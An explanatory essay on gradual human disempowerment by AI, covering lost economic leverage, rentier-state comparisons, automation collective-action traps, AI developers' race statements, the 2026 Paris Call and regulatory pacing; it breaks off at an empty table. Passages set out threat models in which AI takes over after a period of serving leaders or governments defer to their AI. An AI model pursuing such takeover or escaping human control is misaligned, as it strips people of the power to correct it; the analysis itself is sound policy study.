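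*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* estimates that, without countermeasures, in 15 to 20 years institutions would have lost too much human capacity to recover. Commonly proposed countermeasures, such as ways to contest automated decisions, would delay that point to 25 to 35 years away. These figures come from a simulation, not measurements of any institution, so they illustrate how such a delay might work and are not a forecast. *Why do we need social singularity?* argues, by contrast, that the path of AI could branch or reverse.

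The cost of reversing dependence on AI depends heavily on whether alternative suppliers and people with the old skills remain. With money, a society can replace a supplier or a phone mast within months or years, as long as somebody sells an alternative. People can relearn a skill through practice while someone is left to teach it. Once those teachers are gone, a government can only fund attempts to rediscover the skill, which may fail. Keeping some skilled people is fairly cheap by comparison. If the benefits office reviewed a tenth of its claims by hand each year, it would need about 38 caseworkers, who could train the other 340 if the office ever had to review every claim by hand again.

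## Would people still have the power to force a correction?

A benefits office that kept some skilled caseworkers could go back to human decisions, but only if the government wanted it to. If the government didn't, claimants would have to pressure it. People have usually done this through their ability to withhold things such as labour, taxes, votes or obedience. If AI did most of the work, supplied most of the tax revenue and policed the streets, people would lose much of that leverage. They could then want a harm undone and know how to undo it, but have no way to make anyone act.

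### Why elites gave up power

Governments have long depended on their people for money, work and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security forces, and those people can refuse orders. On 9 October 1989, a month before the Berlin Wall opened, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, in East Germany, and the armed police and soldiers waiting nearby did not stop them.

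In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson used a mathematical model to explain why European elites in the nineteenth century gave the vote to poorer people who would probably tax them. They argue that the elites feared revolution and could not prevent it with smaller concessions. When Britain's prime minister, Earl Grey, introduced electoral reform in 1831, he said its principle was "to prevent the necessity of revolution".

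Suppose a country has 90 workers who earn 10 a year each and 10 owners who earn 310 each, so total income is 4,000. If the workers had the vote, they would tax all income at 20%, the most the government can collect before people hide their production, and share the money equally. Everyone would get 8 back, which would leave each worker with 16 and each owner with 256. A revolt would destroy more than two thirds of the economy, leaving each worker with 14 and the owners with nothing.

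The workers can organise a revolt only about one year in ten. They value income 10% less for each year they have to wait, so a steady 1 a year is worth 10 in total. When a revolt is possible, their options are worth:

| Outcome | Value to each worker |
|---|---|
| No concession | 100 |
| Tax and payments only in years when revolt threatens | 111 |
| Revolt | 140 |
| The vote | 160 |

The owners would prefer to make temporary payments, but the workers would revolt anyway because they know the payments will stop when the danger passes. The vote prevents a revolt because it lets workers set taxes in quiet years too. Acemoglu and Robinson later corrected their formal statement of this result, and *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) comments on that correction. In this example, the owners could not gain by stalling either, because paying now and granting the vote at the next threat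 would be worth only 134 to each worker.

Workers who can threaten revolt more often may be less likely to get the vote. If they could threaten revolt in eight years out of ten, the temporary payments would be worth 149, and the owners could keep power by making these payments. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, with Europe's largest socialist party, got a welfare state before it got full democracy. The same reasoning applies to a basic income from a government that no longer needs its people, who could rely on the income only as long as they could force the government to restore it.

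In *Workers of the World, Unite!* (2011), Aidt and Jensen tested the theory on European countries between 1820 and 1938. Unrest at home might have the same causes as reform, so they looked at revolutionary events in neighbouring countries, which could frighten an elite without sharing those causes. They found strong support for the theory and some evidence that war also led to reform. Fear was probably not the only motive, though. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values and competition between parties played some part, especially in extending the vote to women.

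### How automation changes the calculation

Elites can also respond to unrest with force. *Democratization or Repression?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 1999) compares governments that differ in how much they lose by using repression. If a government loses nothing, the elite makes no concessions, and the poor do not revolt because the revolt would fail.

In the example, granting the vote costs each owner 54 a year, so owners will use force if it costs them less than that. Suppose force costs 120, of which 60 is production lost while workers are on strike or in prison, and 60 is soldiers' pay and the risk that soldiers change sides. The owners would then grant the vote. Automated factories would keep running during a strike, which might cut the lost production from 60 to 10. Automated policing might cut the cost of soldiers by the same amount. Either change alone would leave the cost of force at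 70, and the owners would still grant the vote. With both, force would cost 20, and the owners would use it instead of granting the vote.

Automated production could also make people more willing to revolt. If wages fell to 5 while total income doubled, a revolt that preserved the same share of the economy would give each worker 28. But granting the vote would then cost each owner 135 a year instead of 54. Acemoglu and Robinson likewise find that repression becomes more likely as inequality grows, because democracy costs the rich more.

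The pessimistic argument therefore depends heavily on policing, where people still did most of the work in 2026. AI could weaken their influence without replacing all of them. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to help governments predict unrest and stop it early, so governments might need only a smaller, more carefully chosen force.

Another assumption of the model is that nobody can take the vote away once people have it. Citizens of today's democracies already have the vote, so the question for them is whether governments would keep respecting it once they could ignore it with few consequences.

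### The comparison with oil states

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare governments that live on revenue from AI with governments that live on oil. Like Kulveit and colleagues, they think a government looks after its people largely because they pay taxes and could remove it from power. A government that sells oil needs only enough workers to get the oil to port. AI could weaken that incentive further, because it does not run out and could also replace the port workers, clerks and soldiers. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an earlier essay that became part of the series, adds that replacing labour would entrench whoever already holds power.

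Oil wealth does not always lead to neglect. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. Drago and Laine cite the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who argue that credible threats of revolt pushed Oman and most other Gulf monarchies to build welfare states. A ruler's fear of revolt could therefore protect people even when the ruler did not need their taxes, but automated policing might also remove that protection.

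Statistical studies disagree about whether oil makes countries less democratic. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) used data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 and found that oil exporters tended to be more authoritarian, both in the Middle East and elsewhere. Exporters of other minerals followed the same pattern, but exporters of crops did not. This fits the argument about leverage, since farming needs far more workers than mining. Ross found at least limited support for several explanations, including that oil lets governments keep taxes low, buy loyalty and pay for larger security forces.

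Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, objected that oil countries might be authoritarian for other reasons. They followed countries over up to two centuries and found no sign that growing dependence on resources undermined democracy. Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and agreed about the years before the 1970s, when foreign companies kept most of the profits. In the 1970s, governments seized the companies' assets or negotiated better terms. From 1980, countries without much oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of oil producers.

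Researchers still disagree about whether oil hinders democracy. In *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent found no robust long-run effect of oil income on any of their three measures of democracy. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* notes that oil-rich countries in Latin America have on average been more democratic than the rest of the region. If Andersen and Ross are right, the effect depends on whether the government collects the money. That would be a problem for proposals to protect people by taxing AI companies heavily, because such taxes would make the government more like an oil state after 1980.

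Norway is the usual example of a country that avoided the problem. It was a stable democracy with little corruption when it found oil, and it now has a national fund worth more than $300,000 per resident. Drago and Laine also cite a 2019 study in which countries that were already fairly democratic when they found oil did not become less so. This is encouraging for today's democracies, but oil supplies only about 30% of the Norwegian government's revenue, and most Norwegian adults still work and pay taxes. Norway's example therefore shows that good institutions can manage a windfall, but not whether they would last if the state no longer needed its workers.

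### Whether people could keep control through ownership

Tom Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that people could keep economic power without working. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If they do earn wages, competition among easily copied systems may push their pay down to their running costs, leaving them nothing to save. If they earn more than that, governments can tax the income at over 50% and give the money to people.

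In the comments, Kulveit replied that property and taxation both rely on the state to enforce them, so more would depend on the state than does now. Davidson asked why, since property already depends entirely on the state. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* with Kulveit, answered that someone who loses her savings today can still earn a living, whereas a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. His answer is convincing because wages limit how much harm a government can do by confiscating property, and that limit would disappear if people no longer earned wages.

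Duvenaud added that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Another commenter pointed out that such restrictions would keep most AI systems from investing too. Davidson concluded that the restrictions would concentrate wealth among the people allowed to invest, not transfer it to machines. Stock-market listings can remove the legal barrier, but only people with savings could then invest. The richest tenth of American households already own close to nine tenths of the shares that households hold.

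### Whether formal power would still matter

Davidson also expects presidents and chief executives to keep their power, since they would hold office and have truthful AI advisers. Kulveit doubts that holding office guarantees real power. Officials have collected customs duties for the English and later British crown since about the thirteenth century, but the king, who once had a large say in setting and spending them, now has almost none. A government's AI might likewise serve the institution while its leaders merely approved what it proposed. If it served the president personally, a republic would become a dictatorship, and Kulveit expects officials and citizens to fight that. Davidson asked why leaders would not notice what was happening and change the AI's goals.

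Another commenter objected that kings did not lose power gradually and peacefully. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I in 1649, James II lost his throne in 1688, and the French executed Louis XVI in 1793. On this view, later British kings gave up their remaining powers because they had seen what happened to kings who resisted. If so, the comparison fits a violent AI takeover better than a slow loss of influence.

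The objection is right about how the change began, although much of what followed was peaceful. No British monarch has refused to approve an act of Parliament since 1708. But Parliament also relied on leverage in the early conflicts. Charles I had ruled without Parliament for eleven years and recalled it in 1640 because he needed money for a war with the Scots. Parliament could bargain because it controlled taxes the king could not easily replace. A public that the government no longer needed would be in a much weaker position than Parliament was.

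Davidson expects a small group to keep its power. He guesses that if technical alignment is solved, all humans losing power is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Only a few dozen people run the leading states and AI companies, and he expects them to cooperate to protect themselves. One reply was that leaders might knowingly accept a bad deal, such as a century of wealth and power after which their AI takes over.

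If a few people kept power, they could still correct a harm, and others could try to persuade them or hope for a better successor. If nobody kept power, persuasion would be useless because no one could make the correction. Claimants at a benefits office might not notice the difference, since they would have no bargaining power in either case.

### What people could still withhold in 2026

People had not lost most of their economic leverage by late 2026. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average rich country in 2022, far below the share that oil supplies in an oil state. In the United States, individual income and payroll taxes supplied more than four fifths of federal revenue in 2025. Employees' pay and benefits had fallen to just under half of gross domestic income by the third quarter of 2026, but the government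 still depended on people's work.

Strikes have succeeded where employers could not easily replace the strikers, as Hollywood's writers showed in 2023. In October 2024 about 45,000 dockworkers closed ports from Maine to Texas for three days. The contract they ratified the next February raised their pay by 62% over six years and kept limits on automation. American video-game performers began a strike in July 2024 that lasted almost eleven months. Their new contract requires their consent for AI copies of their voices or movements. It also lets them suspend that consent during a strike, so companies cannot use the copies to replace them. Young people who were never hired lack this power because they have no work to stop.

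Courts can protect people who have no economic leverage, as long as the government obeys court rulings. In February 2020 a Dutch court halted a government system that combined personal data to identify people likely to commit welfare fraud, because the system violated their right to privacy.

Consumers can influence companies that compete for their money. Protests by paying users helped bring back GPT-4o in 2025. In early 2026, many Americans deleted ChatGPT after OpenAI agreed to supply the US Defense Department, and within days the company announced stronger wording against domestic surveillance. Critics and employees were also pressing the company, so the loss of customers may not have been the only cause. Benefits claimants can't apply this kind of pressure because they have no other office to go to.

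Local communities have leverage over AI companies because the companies need their permission to build data centres. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks local opposition, counted $98 billion of American data-centre projects delayed or blocked between late March and June 2025. Tucson's city council unanimously rejected one large project that August, but the developer pursued plans to build outside the city. Towns can therefore raise the price of data centres or push them elsewhere more easily than they can stop them. They also lose much of this leverage once a centre is running, and blocking one does not change how a benefits office uses its software.

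Voting is the best evidence that people can have political power without economic leverage. Most pensioners do no paid work and cannot strike, yet governments in rich democracies rarely dare to cut their pensions. Voters can also punish officials over AI's side effects. In November 2025, voters in the US state of Georgia who were angry about electricity bills voted out two members of the commission that regulates the state's power companies, after a campaign partly about demand from data centres. But pensioners live among workers who pay taxes and expect to retire themselves. No democracy has yet had an electorate in which almost nobody's work was needed.

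### Using leverage before it declines

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, workers win a lasting right because they demand it while they can still threaten a revolt. By the same logic, people should bargain over AI while employers and governments still need them. Davidson's advice to postpone work on gradual disempowerment assumes that people will still be able to act later.

Acting early also has drawbacks. People may not yet know which rules they need, and a strike may persuade an employer to automate sooner. They may therefore do better to bargain for general powers than for detailed rules about today's software. The performers' right to suspend consent is one example, since it remains useful however much the technology improves. A legal right to have a person reconsider a benefits decision would be another, as long as the office had to employ people able to do it.

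Broader ownership might also help. Davidson suggests that governments give everyone money from taxes on AI, require them to invest it and let them spend only the returns. At a return of 4%, a grant of 100,000 would provide 4,000 a year without parliament having to approve each payment. People would still depend on the state to protect their property, but a government that wanted to confiscate it would have to take it from every voter.

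Kulveit and colleagues recommend stronger democratic processes and AI delegates that would represent people's interests. A delegate could help a claimant use her existing rights by warning her about a new rule and writing her appeal. But it would not give her anything to withhold if the government ignored the appeal.

Keeping people in the police and army may matter more. In the example with owners and workers, automated factories alone did not make repression worthwhile, because the owners still had to pay soldiers and worry about their loyalty. A law requiring human officers to make arrests and control weapons could therefore leave citizens some leverage even after most other work was automated. Citizens would have to get that law passed before the government automated its security forces, because afterwards the government would have much less reason to agree.

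## Why might a harm that everyone recognises go uncorrected?

People may recognise a harm, want to undo it and be able to undo it together, yet still leave it in place because whoever acts first loses out. For example, even if every region regretted automating its benefits office, each might wait for the others to act first, to avoid being the only one paying for human assessors. Economists call this a collective action problem.

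### Two firms that would both prefer not to automate

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show how harm from layoffs could go uncorrected even if everyone recognises it. A firm that replaces its workers with AI keeps all the savings but suffers only part of the resulting fall in sales, because its workers were also other firms' customers.

In a simple version, two firms each make a profit of 10 and pay wages of 10. AI could do each firm's work for 4, saving the firm 6. Each firm's workers spend 8 of their 10 at the two firms, half at each, and find no other income if they lose their jobs. So when either firm automates, each loses 4 in sales. The rows of the table are one firm's choices, and the entries are that firm's profit.

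| | Other firm keeps its staff | Other firm automates |
|---|---|---|
| Keep staff | 10 | 6 |
| Automate | 12 | 8 |

Each firm earns 2 more by automating, whatever the other firm does. Both therefore automate and earn 8 each, although each would have earned 10 if neither had automated. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Talking to each other does not solve it, because even a firm that believes its rival's promise to keep staff earns more by breaking its own.

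More competition makes the problem worse. With ten such firms, one that automates loses only 0.8 in sales and is 5.2 better off, but if all ten automate, each still ends up with 8. A monopoly would lose the full 8 to save 6, so it would keep its staff.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that a basic income does not change the firms' choice, because it raises their sales whether they automate or not. A tax on automation works if it equals the loss a firm causes to others. With two firms the tax would be 4, which turns a gain of 2 from automating into a loss of 2.

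The trap depends on laid-off workers losing income, so there would be none if they all found equally well-paid jobs. Very cheap AI would also change the example. If AI did the work for 1, both firms would earn 11 after automating, so their owners would have no shared reason to stop and only the workers would lose. In the paper's fuller model, where each further job is harder to automate, firms can still automate too much. With AI at 30% of the wage and illustrative values for the other parameters, firms in a highly competitive market automate twice as much as would maximise their joint profits.

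States face a similar dilemma if automating faster makes them stronger at a rival's expense, and no higher government can tax them for it. But their payoffs may be different. Suppose that automating alone earned 9 instead of 12. Each side would then hold back as long as it trusted the other to do so, and would automate only out of fear that the other would. This is called an assurance game, and promises can work in it because nobody gains by being the first to break them.

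### When the game repeats

Firms and states usually face each other many times, which can make restraint worthwhile. Suppose each firm keeps its staff until it discovers that another has automated, and then automates for good. If firms value profits 20% less for each year they have to wait, a steady 10 a year is worth 50. What a firm can get by cheating depends on how soon the others find out:

| Years before the others respond | Value of cheating, two firms | Value of cheating, ten firms |
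|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44 | 47 |
| 2 | 47 | 53 |
| 3 | 49.8 | 58 |
| 4 | 52 | 61 |

Two firms can sustain restraint if they catch cheating within three years, but ten firms have to catch it within one year. An agreement with more members therefore needs faster checks, although checking more members is more work.

Repetition helps less if automation is hard to undo. A firm that has lost its experienced staff cannot return to restraint after a dispute, so one false accusation could end the agreement permanently. Repetition also helps less if a player expects the leader to gain a lasting advantage, because nobody could punish the leader later.

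### Students who would pay to lose TikTok

The best experiment on this kind of trap concerns social media. For *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2024), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues recruited more than 1,000 students at American colleges in 2023 and asked those who used TikTok or Instagram about deactivating their accounts for four weeks. The researchers compared the answers with real offers of money, which gave the students a reason to answer honestly.

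The students first said how much they would need to be paid to leave while everyone else stayed. They then said how much they would need if the researchers had asked all the other participating students at their university to leave for pay. Finally, they chose whether all the participating students, themselves included, should leave, and whether they would pay for this or need to be paid. The researchers told them that the mass deactivation would happen only if two thirds of the university's students signed up.

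| Average among active users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment wanted to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment wanted to leave if the others were also leaving for pay | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |

*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 60% of TikTok users would have paid for everyone to leave the app, but only 46% of Instagram users would have. When asked why they used an app they wanted gone, students most often mentioned the fear of missing out.

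To test whether the students simply disliked technology companies or other people's phone habits, the researchers repeated the experiment with map apps, which do little to exclude people who don't use them. On average, students wanted to keep those apps. A bigger weakness is that only 57% of the people who began the TikTok survey, and 46% of those who began the Instagram one, agreed to take part in the deactivation study. Instagram users also thought the mass deactivation had only about a 45% chance of happening, so some may have answered carelessly. But students who thought it more likely were willing to pay more for it.

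### Whether AI is a similar trap

Nobody appears to have repeated the full experiment with AI. The nearest equivalent is *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2025), whose two main experiments involved 1,992 parents of teenagers. Parents said what they would pay for a three-month premium AI subscription, worth $60, for their child's education. They offered over 60% more if 80% of other teenagers in their state used AI than if 20% did. Follow-up experiments suggested that wide use did not make parents think AI was better, so they were probably responding to social pressure.

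Some parents, chosen at random, also read that high-school students who had used AI did nearly 20% worse on a later test without it. These parents became much more pessimistic about AI's effect on skills but offered about as much for the subscription as the other parents did. However, 57% of them preferred a world where no students were allowed to use AI, compared with 44% of the other parents. If other users respond the same way, better evidence of a slow harm might increase support for a rule without reducing anyone's use.

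The parents risked nothing by stating a preference for a ban, whereas the students in the TikTok experiment could lose money. The study of parents therefore shows that they want one thing for their own child and another for all children, but not how much they would give up for a ban.

Surveys of what AI is worth to each user cannot show whether users would prefer that everyone gave it up. According to *What is Generative AI Worth?*, in March 2026 American adults would have wanted an average of $124.50 to give up AI chatbots for a month, up from $98 in July 2025. The median was only $11.40, so a minority of keen users accounts for much of the average. TikTok's users also wanted a substantial payment to leave on their own, yet most of them would have paid to have everyone leave. Researchers could similarly ask managers what they would pay for every firm in their industry to keep training juniors.

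### Developers who warn about AI and keep building it

The leading AI developers say they are in a trap, and all of them have kept developing more powerful systems while warning of the dangers. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Elon Musk signed a letter in March 2023 asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, then announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. In September 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance of things going really badly at 25%.

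AI company leaders who favour a slower pace usually say they don't slow down because others would continue without them. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that a slower pace would be better for society, and that he would support a pause if every company and country joined. Dario Amodei of Anthropic also wanted more time, but said that America's adversaries were building the same technology about as fast and that an enforceable agreement with them would be very hard to reach. He said that if the United States stopped selling chips to those adversaries, he and Hassabis could work out the rest between themselves.

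The companies' written policies also depend on what rivals do. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI first, and to help it. Its 2025 safety framework allows the company to relax some requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous system without similar safeguards. Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, but in February 2026 it replaced this with a weaker commitment, partly because it thought that pausing alone would leave less careful developers in the lead.

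Companies in a trap would likely make these statements, but a company that simply wanted to continue might make them too. A company risks little by promising to stop if all the others do, as long as nobody expects them to. Supporting a binding rule with inspections would be more convincing, since the company would have to obey the rule if it were adopted. Some developers also consider the dangers small, so they do not think there is a trap to escape. The executives' warnings are mostly about sudden catastrophes, so they are weak evidence of whether the companies would accept limits on gradual automation.

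### Appeals for a common rule

In October 2025 the non-profit Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that such AI could be safe and the public strongly supported building it. The statement's concerns included economic obsolescence and disempowerment as well as extinction. More than 100,000 people eventually signed it, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the political strategist Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry.

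The signers wanted a rule for all developers, much as the students would pay for everyone to leave TikTok. But the heads of the leading AI companies, who would have had to stop, did not sign. The statement also left open how anyone would check compliance.

In the autumn of 2026, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced models and a possible international oversight body, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. A week later, AI executives met at the White House and signed an accord to police themselves, which Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026) described as "morally binding". Microsoft and Amazon attended but did not sign, according to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*.

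On 9 November 2026 President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call. In the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signers accept that no state or company can manage all the risks alone. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives these signers:

- Nine governments: France, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Finland, Bahrain and Sierra Leone.
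- Nine companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Hugging Face, Cohere, Synthesia, Domyn and Black Forest Labs.

Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, noted that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, although the American treasury secretary took part in the discussions. Stanciuc's list of signers, from the day after the meeting, had only six countries but included a tenth company, Sakana AI.

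The developers that signed promised to build ways of shutting down their models, including during training, and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". All the signers promised to share information about serious incidents. These measures could eventually make broken promises easier to notice, but the signers set no deadlines, penalties or common limits on risk, so they have few specific obligations to break so far. The text concentrates on misuse and loss of control over models, and it encourages wider use of AI. A country could therefore keep every promise in it while its benefits offices dismissed their last assessors.

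### Whether countries have a reason to race

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that competition forces countries to adopt AI carelessly. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that accidents from careless adoption mainly hurt the country that allows them, so governments have their own reasons to be careful. They compare AI with nuclear power. States raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations, and fear of local accidents caused a backlash that held the industry back in many countries. They wrote in 2025 that American rhetoric about racing China was about developing models, and they saw no similar rush to adopt AI carelessly.

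Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar case about self-driving car companies. They think that safety helped to decide which ones succeeded, with regulators' power to revoke licences as a further check. Waymo, which has deployed its cars cautiously, is ahead of its American rivals. Cruise was more aggressive and fell behind after losing its licence, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

The argument is about accidents, but it also works for some slow harms. When a benefits office wrongly refuses claims, the victims are the country's own citizens, so their government has a reason to fix the software whatever other countries do. The argument works less well inside a country, because the people who save money are often not the ones who are harmed. For example, a firm that trains juniors may lose them to rivals that train nobody. Each firm then has a reason to leave the training to others,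 even if all of them will eventually need experienced staff.

Coal is a less reassuring comparison than nuclear power. Burning coal does much of its damage in other countries and later decades, and governments have found it much harder to give up than nuclear power. The essay sets aside military AI, where restraint might expose a country to attack and the incentive to race is strongest.

A delay before the costs arrive can prevent correction even without a rival. Suppose automating an office saves 10 a year from the start but costs 40 a year from the eleventh year. Over twenty years the country loses 200 overall, but a minister who expects to leave after five years sees only a saving of 50. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (2026) describes a similar temptation in a mathematical model. Each person benefits in the short term from delegating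 tasks to AI, but the material that AI produces makes later AI models worse.

Tom Davidson points out that only a few states and companies lead in AI, which is another reason to expect agreement, and that they could use AI to verify that they are keeping to it. The repeated game supports both points, because each player has less to gain by cheating when there are fewer players, and less time to profit from it when monitoring is better.

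His argument is strongest for limits on training large models, because training requires many specialised chips and a lot of electricity, which inspectors can look for. Both sides would also have to trust the AI that did the checking. Limits on everyday use are harder to verify, since thousands of offices decide separately whether a person judges each claim or just signs what the software drafted. A few suppliers could help by recording how long caseworkers spend on each decision, but an office that wanted to avoid the records could run a freely downloadable model instead.

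### How competitors have corrected harms before

Competitors have sometimes accepted a common rule because an authority could impose it on all of them. Many ice-hockey players once went without helmets, partly because they did not want to give opponents an advantage. The National Hockey League made helmets compulsory for new players in 1979, so newcomers who wore one did not have to worry that other newcomers would go without. National governments have this kind of authority over firms and public offices that use AI, but no one has it over states.

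States have managed without such an authority when they were few and each gained more by joining an agreement than by staying out. By 1911, hunting at sea had reduced the fur seals on Alaska's Pribilof Islands to roughly 200,000. The United States, Britain (on behalf of Canada), Japan and Russia agreed to ban hunting at sea. Canada and Japan gave up the most hunting, so the countries that owned the breeding islands compensated them with a share of the skins taken on land. The Pribilof herd grew to more than a million by about 1940. The Montreal Protocol also used trade restrictions and payments to make joining more attractive than staying out. Few states lead in developing AI, and those that control advanced chips could offer access to them in return for restraint, but the Paris Call contains no such bargain.

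States have also needed a way to catch cheats. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons provided for no routine inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly built a huge weapons programme after signing it. Under a 1987 treaty, by contrast, the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's bases and destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles by 1991. Inspectors could count missiles more easily than they could recognise a biological weapons laboratory. For the same reason, an agreement on large data centres looks easier to enforce than one on how much human judgement an office must keep.

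Correction is also more likely when the people making the decision feel the harm themselves. Seal hunters could see their catches shrinking, but a firm that stops training juniors may save money for a decade before it runs short of experts. AI therefore meets some of these conditions among the companies that train models, and fewer among the offices that use them. Within one country, however, parliament could require every benefits office to keep some human assessors, so that no region would fall behind its neighbours by keeping them.

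## How fast do legislatures and regulators respond, compared with AI?

A national parliament could order every benefits office to keep some human assessors, but the order would help only if it took effect while the offices still had them. Legal scholars call this the pacing problem, meaning that technology changes faster than the law that governs it. A slow law does no harm if the correction window is long enough, so it matters how many years a public response takes and how far reliance on AI grows in the meantime.

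A full response has six stages. Researchers gather evidence, politicians take up the problem, the legislature passes a law, a regulator writes detailed rules, officials enforce them, and the people who must obey them change their behavior. An industry that wants more time can dispute the evidence, lobby against the law and sue over the rules.

### Leaded petrol and asbestos

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in two volumes in 2001 and 2013, is a collection of histories of hazards on which governments acted late. For leaded petrol, Needleman and Gee, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, date the first American warning to 1922, when a chemist told the US Public Health Service that lead from exhausts would probably hang over busy streets. The response then went as follows:

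| Stage | From | To | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | First warning, 1922 | Senate hearings, 1966 | 44 |
| Agenda and law | Senate hearings, 1966 | Clean Air Act, 1970 | 4 |
| Rules | Clean Air Act, 1970 | Limits on lead in petrol, 1973 | 3 |
| Enforcement | Limits, 1973 | Industry loses in court, 1976 | 3 |
| Effect | Court ruling, 1976 | Last sales for road vehicles, end of 1995 | 20 |

Gathering evidence took longest because, for decades, the industry and scientists it paid did almost all the research. Robert Kehoe, the most prominent of those scientists, compared workers who handled the lead additive with others in the same plant, who had also absorbed lead. He then looked for an unexposed group in a remote Mexican farming village, found lead there too, and concluded that such levels were natural and harmless. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson showed they were not natural.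 Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, had predicted in 1925 that "conditions will grow worse so gradually" that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the government noticed.

The final stage took twenty years, but some of the benefit came much sooner. Between 1976 and 1980, the amount of lead added to petrol halved, and the average American's blood lead fell by 37%. Luck also helped. General Motors had helped bring leaded petrol to market but had since sold its share of the business, and in 1970 it announced that it would fit catalytic converters to its cars. Lead ruins these converters, so a powerful company now wanted lead removed from petrol.

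In April 1983 a British royal commission recommended lead-free petrol, and the government accepted the advice within half an hour. A well-funded campaign had made the issue popular, and an election was close. But leaded petrol stayed on sale for another 17 years, until 2000, according to a report from the Oxford Lead Symposium.

Regulating asbestos took even longer. Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, described how asbestos dust damaged workers' lungs in 1898. Britain introduced dust controls in 1931, but officials had brought only two prosecutions under them by 1968, according to Gee and Greenberg's *Asbestos*. The government decided on a complete ban in 1998, a century after Deane's report, and European Union members had until 2005 to follow. The United States didn't ban the remaining uses of asbestos until March 2024, according to Scientific American's *Asbestos Is Finally Banned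 in the U.S.*

Gee and Greenberg attribute part of the delay to what they call the "latency lacuna". Asbestos diseases appear 10 to 40 years after exposure, so the evidence available at any time came from the dustier factories of the past. Manufacturers could always reply that conditions had improved, and nobody could test this for decades. AI suppliers can make a similar reply after a much shorter delay. If auditors spend two years studying the benefits office's software, the supplier can answer that it has replaced that version.

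A study for Greenpeace Netherlands, which Gee and Greenberg cite, estimated that a Dutch asbestos ban in 1965 instead of 1993 would have spared about 34,000 of an expected 52,600 victims. Greenpeace was hardly a neutral sponsor, but delaying a ban does serious harm when a disease has a long latency, because people keep falling ill for decades after exposure stops.

These cases are unusually bad because the Agency chose hazards where the warnings proved right and the response came late. They do not show how long governments typically take. The ozone treaty came only thirteen years after the first warning.

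### Emergency laws

Legislatures can also act within days. The investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008. Two weeks later the US House of Representatives rejected a $700 billion bank rescue, share prices fell sharply that afternoon, and Congress passed a revised version on 3 October. The British government introduced its Coronavirus Act on 19 March 2020, and it became law on 25 March. On 27 March the United States enacted an economic relief package worth about $2 trillion.

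Both emergencies had a recognisable beginning and a measure that got worse every day, such as share prices or deaths. The laws mostly handed out money, so few powerful groups opposed them, and tax offices and central banks already had ways to deliver it. Responses to slow harms have none of these advantages. The European Environment Agency observes that preventing a hazard has definite costs that come soon, while the costs of doing nothing are spread out and come later.

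The financial crisis also shows that governments make structural reforms much more slowly than they provide relief. The rescue took 18 days. Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, its main bank reform, in July 2010, 22 months after Lehman failed. Regulators finished one of the act's best-known rules, which stops banks from speculating with their own money, in December 2013 and gave banks until July 2015 to comply. Changing how benefits offices use AI would also be a structural reform, even if a scandal prompted it.

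### The European Union's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models, so lawmakers added them during the negotiations.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
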